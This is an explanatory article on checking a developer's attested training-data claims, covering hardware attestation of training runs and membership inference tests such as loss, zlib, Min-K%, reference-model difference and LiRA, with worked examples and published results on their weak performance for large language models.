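# Checking attested training-data claims against a model's final weights

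## What an attested training record says and what the weights could add

A language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and most of what it can do comes from the text its developer trained it on. People outside the company often want to know what that text was. A publisher may ask whether its books were included, and a regulator may ask whether the developer used only the sources it listed. The developer can answer with a written statement, but the reader has to take the developer's word for it. Hardware attestation adds a record, signed by a processor, of which software a machine loaded and, if that software keeps track, which data files it read during training.

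The finished model is a second source of evidence about the training run. Researchers have devised statistical tests for traces of particular texts in a trained model, and their results might support or contradict the signed record. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes this task from ordinary assessment, in which an assessor tries to discover what data a developer used. A verifier is given a dataset and a model and must confirm or refute the claim that the developer trained the model on that dataset. Inspecting the dataset cannot verify the claim, because a developer can show the inspector a clean dataset and train on a different one.

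### From text to weights

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the training text into tokens (words, fragments of words or single characters) and gives each a number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "harbour" and the model gave it a probability of 0.10, the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.20, the loss would be about 1.6.

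The model computes its probabilities from a very large set of numbers called weights. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. The final weights are the values at the end of training, and a checkpoint is a copy the developer saves partway through. The first and longest stage, pretraining, uses a huge general collection of text. Post-training then changes the weights further through fine-tuning on smaller chosen datasets and through reinforcement learning, which shifts the model towards outputs that earn a high score.

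Each training update lowers the loss on some particular text, and part of that effect can survive in the final weights, even though they contain no list of the training documents. A document from the training data (a member) may therefore have a slightly lower loss under the final weights than if the developer had left it out. Most tests on the weights use some version of this difference. Its size has to be measured by experiment, but there is reason to expect it to be small for a document with a single exposure, meaning one appearance in a training stream that may run to trillions of tokens.

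### How a machine signs a training run

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected mode of a processor that keeps the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators, from reading or altering what runs inside. In data centres, the protected unit is usually a whole virtual machine. Attestation also depends on a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

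The idea of signing for a training run is a few years old. In *GOAT* (2020), a design in which a protected environment supervises training on a graphics processor, the environment signs

SHA256( SHA256(weights) ‖ version number ‖ SHA256(dataset) ‖ client's key ),

where SHA256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a more general framework, which could sign for a model's accuracy or for a single output as well as for its training. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extended the approach to language models, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Their prototype shows what happens at each stage.

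First the hardware measures the code. When the host creates the virtual machine, a trusted module hashes the software image before the machine starts. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how a separate security processor does this on AMD's equivalent chips, one page of memory at a time. The processor hashes each page's contents together with its address, its permissions and the running hash so far, so loading the same pages in a different order gives a different result.

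Next the training program reads and hashes the data. If the dataset fits in protected memory, one hash at loading time is enough. Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could alter a file after the program hashes it but before it is used. The prototype therefore hashes each record when it is used. Since training draws records in random order, an ordinary running hash would differ each time, so Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash. It turns each record, joined to its position number, into a large number and multiplies these numbers together modulo a prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. For example, 3, 5 and 7 multiplied modulo 11 give 6 in any order. Because the position numbers are included, the hash changes if the operator swaps records.

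The program also hashes the model's architecture, the training settings and the tokenizer, and collects a signed token showing that the graphics processor is also running in protected mode. When training ends, the program hashes the output weights. It passes all these hashes and the verifier's challenge to the main processor, which authenticates them together with the launch measurement. A special-purpose protected program then checks and signs the result. AMD's reports have only 64 bytes for this added data, so the usual method on AMD processors is to write a longer manifest and put its hash in the report.

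A verifier then checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, compares the launch measurement with that of software it has examined, and compares the data hashes with reference values. None of this requires the developer to hand over the data.

Attestation added little time to a small training run. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model of 124 million weights, on a collection of books in a little under seven hours. Hashing the dataset in memory and signing the training record added about three seconds, while hashing one data record at a time added 24 minutes. They used one graphics processor and left attested training across many machines to future work. Large runs use hundreds or thousands of chips at once, according to Shavit (2023) in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that work on confidential computing still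 concentrates on running models and leaves training to future projects. For now, a complete attested record of a frontier pretraining run remains a design goal.

### Records for the whole supply chain

A model's history usually includes more than one training run, and some proposals cover the longer chain. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a training record might contain: dataset versions and hashes, the rules for sampling from them, training scripts, software libraries, settings and random seeds, the type of chip, start and end times, and hashes of the logs and outputs. The producer signs these claims and ties them to the hash of the released model, so that nobody can attach them to another file. A checkpoint "gate" at the receiving organisation then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. This is a position paper with an evaluation plan but no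 results yet. Such a signature also proves less than a hardware one, because it identifies who made the claim but doesn't show that the claim is true.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) again relies on hardware. Its software hashes everything that enters and leaves each stage, and signs a record of the stage with a key generated in the protected environment. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, which forms a chain from the prepared data to the deployed model. The records go into a public-style log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone remove old ones without detection. Training overhead stayed under 8% in two fine-tuning case studies. The security argument assumes the log's operator is trustworthy, but Spoczynski and colleagues expect some operators to be model vendors, which would be awkward when the claim is about the vendor's own data.

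### What the signature leaves open

The launch measurement covers only what the machine holds at launch. Asad and colleagues note that it omits file systems the machine mounts later, code it downloads, and any change while it is running. Training data is normally on a file system mounted after launch. Hashing the data inside the protected machine closes this gap, provided the verifier has read the training program closely enough to know that it hashes everything it trains on.

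Even then, the measured program may not behave as written. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that existing attestations capture only a single moment, and that common machine-learning libraries have had flaws that let an attacker take over a running program or substitute weights after the hashing. Their remedy is to monitor the program's writes to memory. When they tested it on small classifiers answering requests, it multiplied running time by between 1.07 and 2.13 on average. They did not try it on training a language model, which is a much larger undertaking.

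When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the training record can include that model's hash, and a verifier can use the hash to find the model's earlier record if one exists. If the developer downloaded the starting model from a public site with no record, the signed data may be only a few thousand examples, added to a model trained on trillions of unknown tokens.

A hash also identifies a file without describing its contents, so a file named "licensed-news" could hold anything. Duddu and colleagues therefore assume two separate roots of trust: the chip maker's keys, and outside certifiers who vouch for facts such as where a dataset came from. Code inside the protected machine can compute some properties itself, such as the distribution of word lengths in the same data it hashes, but it cannot establish that a publisher gave permission.

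Finally, attestation depends on the security of the hardware. Asad and colleagues report that researchers chained firmware flaws to extract the root secret from one generation of AMD chips, which let them forge attestation reports for those chips. AMD has since patched the initial route in. Physical attacks are a harder problem here. The design relies on whoever hosts the machine not to tamper with the silicon or tap the memory bus, and recent practical attacks of that kind have succeeded. A cloud customer may reasonably trust the cloud company not to attempt them, but a developer with its own data centre is both the host and the party whose claim is in question, and it has the access, time and motive to do so. Shavit, who is concerned with rules on training between rival states, asks for a system that withstands government hacking groups capable of hardware attacks, a far stricter requirement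 than the chip makers set themselves.

### Four kinds of claim

A hypothetical developer, Tarn, has a model with seven billion weights. The model's signed training record contains the measurement of the virtual machine, the hashes of 12,000 data files, a note that training began from random weights, settings for a single pass over the data, and the hash of the final weights. The files are in three groups, which are web pages, licensed medical journals, and out-of-copyright books. Tarn publishes the record and makes four claims based on it.

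- Inclusion: the run used a declared corpus. Tarn tells a hospital that the model trained on the medical journals.
- Exclusion: the run did not use a named corpus. Tarn tells Harrow, a publisher, that none of Harrow's novels went in.
- Completeness: the run used nothing beyond the declared data. Tarn tells a regulator that the 12,000 files are all there was.
- Origin: these weights came from this run. Tarn tells everyone that the model on its website is the one in the record.

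The record supports claims of inclusion better than claims of exclusion. A verifier who holds the journals in the same format can check that they were included by hashing the files and looking for a match. The lack of a match is only weak evidence of exclusion, since a copy of a novel with different line breaks has a different hash, and so does a web page that quotes three chapters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the absence of a prohibited dataset among the properties that attestation might verify. Verifying it would require a person or a trusted program to search the contents of the declared files, and the completeness claim would also have to hold.

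Completeness is the hardest claim to test from outside. Harrow knows which novels to look for, but the regulator doesn't know which documents might be missing from the record, and a single undeclared one would make the claim false. Anyone can check origin by hashing the published weights and comparing the result with the record, so it seems the easiest claim to test. But the hashes won't match if Tarn has compressed the weights for release, even if the record is accurate, and the comparison proves nothing if Tarn forged the record. To detect a forgery, a verifier would need other methods, such as repeating part of the training or comparing the weights with saved checkpoints.

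### Evidence that bypasses the chip

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), when training takes place in a confidential environment, only the trained model discloses information about the training data. This disclosure is a privacy risk, but it can also help with verification. A verifier with Tarn's weights can run Harrow's novels through the model on its own computers and compare the losses with those on similar novels that Tarn could not have used. This procedure does not depend on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Someone with a stolen signing key can forge a record of any training run, but the key does not change the loss that a given set of weights produces on a given page.

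The test doesn't depend on the hardware or the keys, but it does depend partly on Tarn, which supplies the weights and perhaps also the list of documents that were supposedly in or out of the training data. If Tarn lets the verifier query the model only through Tarn's own servers, the verifier must also trust that the servers run the right weights, and proving that may require more attestation. Shavit models the developer as a "covert adversary", one who breaks the rule only if it can still appear compliant, and such a developer would study the test beforehand.

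Chantasantitam and colleagues rule out tests of this family as a way of producing attestations because the tests do not meet the requirements they set for efficiency, scale, versatility and security. This seems a sound argument against replacing the signed record with such tests. But a second check can be worth having at a much lower standard, as long as it fails for different reasons than the first and the verifier knows how often it fails.

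### Measuring how good a test is

Suppose Tarn gives the verifier 1,000 documents that it trained on (members) and 1,000 comparable documents that it held back from training (non-members). A test scores each document and flags those above a threshold. It flags 300 members and 50 non-members.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of members that the test flags | 300 of 1,000 is 30% |
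| False-positive rate | Share of non-members that the test flags | 50 of 1,000 is 5% |
| AUC | Chance that a random member scores above a random non-member; 0.5 is guessing | At 0.75, the member scores higher in about 75 of 100 random pairs |
| Precision | Share of flagged documents that are members, for a given share of members in the pool | With half the pool members, 300 of 350 flags are right, or 86% |
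| p-value | Chance of a result at least this extreme if the documents were all non-members | 12 or more flags among 100 independent non-members: about 0.004 |
| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable the result is if a claim is true than if it is false | For "this document is a member", a flag has a ratio of 30% / 5% = 6 |

AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it can hide what a verifier most needs to know, which is how many members the test catches when false alarms are rare. Precision depends on the share of members in the pool. In a pool of 100,000 documents of which only 1,000 are members, the same test flags 300 members and 4,950 non-members, so its precision falls from 86% to under 6% even though its error rates are unchanged.

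The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from the starting odds. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. In the large pool, the odds that a given document is a member start at 1 to 99. A flag raises them to 6 to 99, which is again a probability of just under 6%. A p-value is a probability computed on the assumption that the documents were non-members. It does not give these odds, and a claim can still be improbable when the p-value is small.

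The ratio also applies to a negative result. The test fails to flag 70% of members and 95% of non-members, so the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. If Harrow thought there was a 50% chance that one of its novels was in the data, getting no flag would lower that to about 42%.

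## How a membership test scores one document

A membership inference test computes a single number from a document and a model, and the verifier calls the document a member if the number passes a threshold. Most of these tests come from privacy research, which worries that an outsider could find out whether a person's record was in a dataset, so the papers usually call them attacks. The simplest tests use only the probabilities that the model gives to the document's own tokens, while the most demanding can need hundreds of specially trained models. Most refinements address the problem that some text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it.

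Suppose Harrow tests the phrase "of the drowned lighthouse keeper", from one of its novels, on Tarn's model. Harrow also has a reference model, which is similar but was trained without the novel. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real test would use a much longer passage.

| | of | the | drowned | lighthouse | keeper | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, Tarn's model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.6 | |
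| Natural logarithm | −0.693 | −1.386 | −2.303 | −3.912 | −0.511 | −1.761 |
| Probability, reference model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.6 | |
| Natural logarithm | −0.693 | −1.386 | −2.526 | −4.605 | −0.511 | −1.944 |

### Average loss

The simplest test uses the loss itself. For a document of n tokens, the score is the mean log-probability:

score = (1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it)

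This is the average loss with the sign reversed, so a higher score (closer to zero) suggests membership. Harrow's phrase scores −1.761. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, or about 5.8 here. Perplexity ranks documents in the same order as the average loss.

The test goes back to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), who also designed the experiment that later work uses to judge such tests. Someone trains a model on a sample from a population, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the tester a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population. The tester guesses which it is, and the tester's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Yeom and colleagues proved that if the tester guesses "non-member" with a probability proportional to the model's loss on the record,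 this advantage equals the gap between the model's average loss on new data and on its training data, divided by the largest possible loss. This tester therefore has no advantage when the model's average loss is the same on both.

The verifier still has to choose a threshold. One option is the model's average training loss. Another is the threshold that gives a chosen false-positive rate on known non-members, but that rate may not be achievable. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), the lowest false-positive rate the loss test could reach on one dataset was 10%, so no threshold would have met a 1% target.

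Many non-members are easy to predict, so their losses are as low as those of any member. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on half of a standard collection and ran the loss test on both halves. The test was right about 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which should be the most likely members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members. A high loss was therefore good evidence that an image was not in the training data, but a very low loss was almost no evidence that it was.

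That is only limited help to Tarn in showing that the novels were absent. The classifier had learned to label every one of its training images correctly, so a badly predicted image was probably not one of them. A language model trained for a single pass still has a high loss on much of its training text, so a high loss on a novel is much weaker evidence that the novel was absent.

### Allowing for repetitive text

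An early correction for easy text needs no extra access to the model. It comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), another paper with Carlini as first author, which looked for memorised passages in 200,000 samples of text generated by GPT-2. Ranking the samples by loss brought up a lot of junk, such as the same phrase over and over ("I love you. I love you..."). The paper's remedy was to compress each sample with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, and divide:

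zlib score = average loss / compressed length in bits

A low score points towards membership, because the model predicts the text better than its compressibility would suggest. In an invented example, two passages are each 500 characters long. One repeats "I love you" throughout, with an average loss of 0.2 and a compressed length of 200 bits. The other is a page of a novel, with a loss of 1.2 and a compressed length of 2,400 bits. The repeated phrase looks much more like a member by loss alone, but its zlib score is 0.0010 and the novel's is 0.0005, so the novel looks more like a member by zlib score.

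The top of this fraction is an average per token and the bottom is a total, so a longer document gets a lower score just for being longer. This made no difference in the original study because every sample had 256 tokens, but a verifier would have to cut documents to equal lengths. Zlib also relies only on patterns within the passage it compresses. It therefore compresses a page of standard legal wording about as badly as a page of original prose, even though a language model predicts the legal wording far more easily.

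The study also compared a text's loss with its loss in lower case, and took the lowest perplexity of any 50-token stretch in case a memorised passage sat inside unfamiliar text. Across all its methods, 604 of 1,800 selected candidates were memorised. The candidates were passages that GPT-2 had generated and that had extreme scores, so this figure isn't a success rate for documents a publisher submits.

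### Looking only at the hardest tokens

Average loss also mixes informative tokens with uninformative ones. Almost any model gives "of" and "the" a fair probability in the right place, and in a long document such words can obscure the few informative ones. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the least probable tokens. They hypothesized that an unseen document tends to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on a document makes such outliers less likely.

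Min-K% score = mean of ln p over the K% of tokens with the lowest probability

With K at 40, two of Harrow's five tokens remain, "drowned" and "lighthouse", so the score is (−2.303 − 3.912) / 2, or −3.107. As with mean log-probability, a higher score suggests membership. Shi and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 50 on a separate set of documents, found that 20 worked best, and used it in all their experiments.

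The test needs only the token probabilities that the loss test already uses. Shi and colleagues designed it for outsiders, who usually can't train a reference model because they lack the data and the money. But it only partly solves the problem of easy text. A document made entirely of common words has no outliers, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag such documents even when the model never trained on them.

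### Comparing each token with its alternatives

A low probability can also mean different things in different places. If a sentence could continue in dozens of ways, a probability of 0.2 may make a token the model's first choice. In a more predictable sentence, the same 0.2 may be a distant second. Min-K%++, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, adjusts for this by comparing each token with everything the model might have put in its place:

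token score = (ln p(token) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of ln p over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability, and σ is the standard deviation computed with the same weights. The document's score is the mean of the lowest K% of its token scores.

Suppose the vocabulary has only ten tokens and the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. If the other nine share the remaining 0.8 equally, μ is −2.26, σ is 0.32 and the actual token scores +2. If one other token has nearly all of the 0.8, μ is −0.50, σ is 0.55 and the actual token scores −2. Min-K% would give the actual token the same score in both cases.

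Zhang and colleagues justify the score by arguing that training raises the probability of the training text, so a training example should tend to be at a local peak, where changing any one part of it makes it less probable. They could check this directly only on an image model, where altering single pixels of a training image did lower its estimated likelihood. For text, they used the comparison across the vocabulary in place of a peak.

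Min-K%++ needs the full list of next-token probabilities at every position, so the five probabilities for Harrow's phrase are not enough to compute it. Companies that offer a model only through an online service often don't provide the rest. Min-K%++ also doesn't distinguish a document from similar text. In a phrase such as "once upon a time", the model is likely to rank the later words first whether it learned them from this document or from many others. Wu and Cao (2025) similarly object in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* that a sentence can consist mostly of familiar words without having been in the training data.

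Researchers still propose variations that use a single model. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, bases its score on the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction. None of these variations can measure how predictable the document would have been if the model had not trained on it. When Zhang and colleagues took members and non-members from the same sources, Min-K%++ reached an average AUC of only 0.587 on their largest model.

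### Subtracting a reference model

A second model gives a direct estimate of how predictable the document is anyway. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, recommended adjusting each score for the difficulty of the example, and found that this greatly reduced false positives. In its simplest form, the score is a subtraction:

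difference = mean log-probability under the tested model − mean log-probability under the reference model

With several reference models, the verifier subtracts their average. Harrow's phrase gives −1.761 − (−1.944) = +0.183. The two models assign the same probabilities to "of", "the" and "keeper", so these tokens cancel out. The whole difference comes from "drowned" and "lighthouse", which Tarn's model predicts better than the reference does. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* used a ratio of losses instead. Here that ratio is 1.761 / 1.944, or 0.91, and a ratio below 1 corresponds to a positive difference.

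The result depends on the choice of reference model. If Tarn's model trained on more fiction than the reference model did, it will probably predict most novels better, including novels it never saw, and the difference will be positive for all of these. The reference model's size also matters. The GPT-2 study compared the largest version with smaller versions trained on the same data, on the reasoning that smaller models memorise less. But the difference then also reflects the larger model's greater general skill, and the smaller model may have learned something from the tested document too.

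Even with a well-matched reference, the test can confuse easy members with hard non-members. Both models may predict an easy member so well that the difference is close to zero. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes how the adjusted scores of these members overlap with those of hard-to-predict non-members. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) finds that the adjustment raises the scores of some non-members that the plain loss test would have classified correctly. A single threshold on the difference therefore treats +0.183 the same for every document, although how unusual that value is might vary greatly between documents.

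### LiRA

To find out what is ordinary for a particular document, Carlini and colleagues developed the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. It estimates how the document scores across many models that trained on it and many that did not. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Draw many random training sets from data like the tested model's, arranged so that half of them contain the document.
2. Train a model on each set with the same architecture and method as the tested model. The papers call these shadow models.
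3. Score the document on every shadow model, and fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on it and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. Score the document on the tested model, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

In symbols, where s is the tested model's score and N(s; μ, σ) is the height at s of a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

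likelihood ratio = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out)

Suppose Harrow's phrase has a mean score of −1.80 on models that trained on it and −1.95 on models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The observed score of −1.761 is 0.39 standard deviations above the first mean and 1.89 above the second. The likelihood ratio is exp((1.89² − 0.39²) / 2), or about 5.5. If Harrow started at even odds, the result would raise the probability of membership to about 85%.

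The ratio depends on the spread of the scores as well as their means. If the standard deviation were 0.30 in both groups, with the same means and observed score, the ratio would be only about 1.2, but the difference from a reference model's average would be unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues chose this form because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same evidence catches more members at a given false-positive rate. This guarantee assumes that the two distributions are right, but the verifier has to estimate them from a limited number of models. Raw losses and probabilities don't follow a normal curve well, so for their image classifiers Carlini and colleagues first converted each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)). The example with Harrow's phrase leaves out this step.

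An "offline" version of the test takes less compute. It uses only models that did not train on the document, so the verifier can train them before knowing which documents to test. It measures how often a non-member would score at least as high as the document did. This frequency is a p-value rather than a likelihood ratio, and for Harrow's phrase it is about 3%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than that of the best full version with the same number of shadow models.

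At that false-positive rate, the full LiRA test caught 8.4% of members on one set of image classifiers, against 1.3% for the reference difference and almost none for plain loss. The gain was smaller on text. With a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over half of a collection of Wikipedia sentences, LiRA caught 1.4% of members, compared with 1.1% for the reference difference and 0.1% for plain loss. A LiRA flag had a likelihood ratio of about 84 on the images and 14 on the text. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the usual benchmark among tests that use reference models.

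Cost is the main obstacle. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their experiments, which was feasible because each of the smaller image classifiers took about six minutes to train. One set of shadow models can serve for many documents, as long as each document is in a random half of the training sets. But repeating Tarn's full run even a few dozen times would be far too expensive for most auditors. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applied LiRA to language models of up to one billion weights, a seventh the size of Tarn's.

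A verifier can get some idea in advance of whether training shadow models would be worthwhile. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success depends strongly on the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. A verifier with samples of both can calculate this ratio without training anything. If it is very close to 1, using shadow models will probably reveal little about membership.

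### What an auditor of an attested run may hold

Wu and Cao treat full access to a model and its training data as unrealistic for an attacker, since someone who has the training data doesn't need to infer what was in it. But an auditor of an attested run may have the data that Tarn declared and still need to know whether the declaration is true. What else the auditor has depends on what Tarn agrees to provide, because a signed record contains only hashes of such material.

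If Tarn hands over the final weights, the auditor can calculate every probability on its own computers, including the full vocabulary distributions that Min-K%++ requires. The auditor can also use tests based on gradients, which describe how training on a text would change each weight. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) proposes one such test.

With the recipe (the architecture, tokenizer, training program and settings), the auditor can build reference models that resemble Tarn's. Yeom and colleagues noted early on that anyone who knows the training algorithm can run it repeatedly on new samples and measure how the errors are distributed. LiRA requires the same knowledge. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) assumes that the tester knows the architecture, the training algorithm and something about the data distribution. Shi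 and colleagues considered access to this information unrealistic for outsiders testing a large language model, but an auditor might get all of it from the developer. The auditor would still have to pay for the computing, and might settle for smaller reference models that match less well.

The declared data provides the right kind of text for training the reference models. It can also help set a threshold if Tarn held back comparable documents for the auditor to use as known non-members. To test the claim that the training data included the medical journals, the auditor needs reference models trained without them, so it has to remove the journals from the declared data or divide them at random, as LiRA does.

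Training the reference model on the declared data is risky when the declaration is in doubt. Suppose Tarn secretly trained on thousands of modern novels, but the only books in its declared files are out of copyright. Tarn's model will then predict modern fiction in general better than a reference model trained on those files. Harrow's novels will show a positive difference, but so will modern novels that Tarn never used. The auditor would have reason to suspect that the declaration is incomplete, but couldn't tell from this which novels Tarn had used.

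An earlier checkpoint could provide a reference without any retraining. If the record shows that a document came up late in training, a checkpoint saved before that point has the same architecture and earlier data but was not trained on the document. The auditor must allow for the model's general improvement between the checkpoint and the final weights. If Harrow's phrase gained 0.183 over that period, and similar phrases the model never trained on gained 0.170, only 0.013 is left as possible evidence of membership. The comparison also depends on the recorded order of the data being correct. If the novel was in fact used before the checkpoint, both sets of weights could reflect it, and the difference could disappear even though the novel was a member.

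## Why tests on single documents come close to guessing

Published results briefly suggested that even the simple tests worked well on large language models. Several studies, including the one that introduced Min-K%, reported AUCs of about 0.8 without training any reference models. Most of this success disappeared when other researchers compared members with non-members of the same kind, and later work with far stronger tests has recovered only part of it.

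### Five tests on the Pythia models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran a large comparison on Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The Pile is a public collection of text from many sources, already divided into training and held-out parts, so Duan and colleagues could take members from the first part and non-members from the second. They removed near-duplicates and cut each document to at most 200 words.

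Four of the five tests were plain loss, zlib, Min-K% and the difference from a reference model. The fifth, the neighbourhood attack, replaces a few words in the document to make several near-copies, then subtracts their average loss from the document's own. If the model trained on that exact wording, the document's loss should be unusually low compared with that of its near-copies.

The table gives the AUCs for the models with 160 million and 12 billion weights that EleutherAI trained on the deduplicated Pile.

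| Test | Whole Pile, 160M | Whole Pile, 12B | Wikipedia, 12B | GitHub code, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.678 |
| zlib | 0.505 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.690 |
| Min-K% | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.683 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.499 | 0.511 | 0.520 | 0.660 |
| Reference difference | 0.511 | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.559 |

No test reached an AUC of 0.6 with any of the models on any source except the GitHub code. To see what this would mean for Harrow, suppose the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves with the same spread. An AUC of 0.558 then corresponds to a true-positive rate of about 7.5% at a false-positive rate of 5%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If Harrow started at even odds, a flag would raise the probability of membership to 60%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to about 49%.

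Even the reference test's small lead depended on which reference model was used. Duan and colleagues tried several and found that most gave poor results and combining them all was no better. A good reference model must have been trained on the same kind of text but mostly on different documents, which is hard to arrange when developers collect much of their text from the same source, the web.

### One exposure in a very large dataset

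Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons for these results. The first is that developers pretrain large models on a huge amount of text and go through it about once.

Pythia's saved checkpoints gave some evidence for this. At each checkpoint, Duan and colleagues took members only from the most recent 100 training steps, so that the model had always seen them equally recently. The tests were near chance at the start, improved quickly over the next few thousand steps, and then slowly got worse. Duan and colleagues suspect that a model fits its data closely while it has seen little text for its size, and relies more on general patterns later. On one model, with 2.8 billion weights, the tests stayed near chance throughout.

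They then examined models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of passes over parts of C4, a public collection of web pages. The AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of passes. Many earlier successes came from models trained for more than ten passes over a small dataset, conditions very different from pretraining. Tarn declares a single pass in its record. If that is accurate, Harrow's novels would be hard to detect even if Tarn had used them.

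### Non-members that the model has partly seen

Second, a held-out document usually contains text that also appears in the training data. Duan and colleagues checked whether each run of seven consecutive words in held-out documents occurred anywhere in the Pile's training part. On average, the share that did was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 41.0% for medical papers from PubMed Central, and 76.9% for GitHub code. These shared runs include quotations, set phrases and standard passages that many authors reuse. Because the model has trained on this text, its loss on those parts of a held-out document is lower, just as it would be for a document in the training data.

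Non-members with less overlap were easier to distinguish from members, as this explanation predicts. But overlap can't fully explain the results, because GitHub had the most overlap of these sources and also the highest AUCs.

The distinction between members and non-members is also unclear for texts that nearly match the training data. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in some members, the tests classified the altered texts as non-members, often with higher confidence than for real non-members. Harrow might therefore get a misleading result after testing one edition of a novel if Tarn had trained on another. Nearly all of the text would have been in the training data, and Harrow would probably regard that as use of the novel, whatever the test result.

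### Comparing old text with new

The earlier AUCs of about 0.8 came largely from the choice of non-members. WikiMIA, the test set that accompanied Min-K%, uses Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. This is convenient when a developer keeps its training data secret, because a model can't have trained on an article that didn't exist yet. But the two groups differ in their dates, names and subjects. A model will often have a high loss on an article about a recent event because its training data didn't cover the event, so a test can score well on WikiMIA by distinguishing old articles from new ones.

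In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) checked for this problem with "blind" tests, which use a document's text but never consult the model, so they can't detect anything about training. A crude blind test might label an article a non-member if it mentions 2023 or any later year. Yet simple blind tests reliably separated members from non-members in the benchmarks researchers were using. They concluded that these evaluations could not be trusted, and that nobody should rely on membership inference tests for copyright detection.

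Meeus, Shilov and colleagues raised the same problem in a review of the field, *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)* (2024). If a blind test succeeds on a benchmark, that benchmark can't distinguish a test of membership from a test of age. A model-based test may still have detected more than the date, but results with matched documents suggest that age explained much of the earlier success.

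Harrow could easily make the same mistake, because it needs novels that Tarn could not have used, and the obvious choice is novels published after Tarn finished training. A poor comparison can raise or lower a test's AUC, so it could lead Harrow to accuse Tarn wrongly or to miss real use of its novels. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built matched and unmatched versions of the same test sets for seven kinds of text. Every test they tried changed significantly on at least three of the seven, and each test's largest change in AUC was between 0.09 and 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the unmatched version raised the AUC of the loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib test by 0.31.

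### More than 4,000 reference models

These results left open the possibility that the tests were at fault. Duan and colleagues had not tried LiRA because of the compute it requires. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the large LiRA study mentioned above, later retitled *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

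Hayes and colleagues pretrained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. In each experiment, they trained every model on a random half of a pool of C4 documents, so members and non-members differed only by chance. The largest pool had 100 million documents, while earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 100,000. They used 128 reference models for each test. In the main experiment, they trained each model for one pass on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing.

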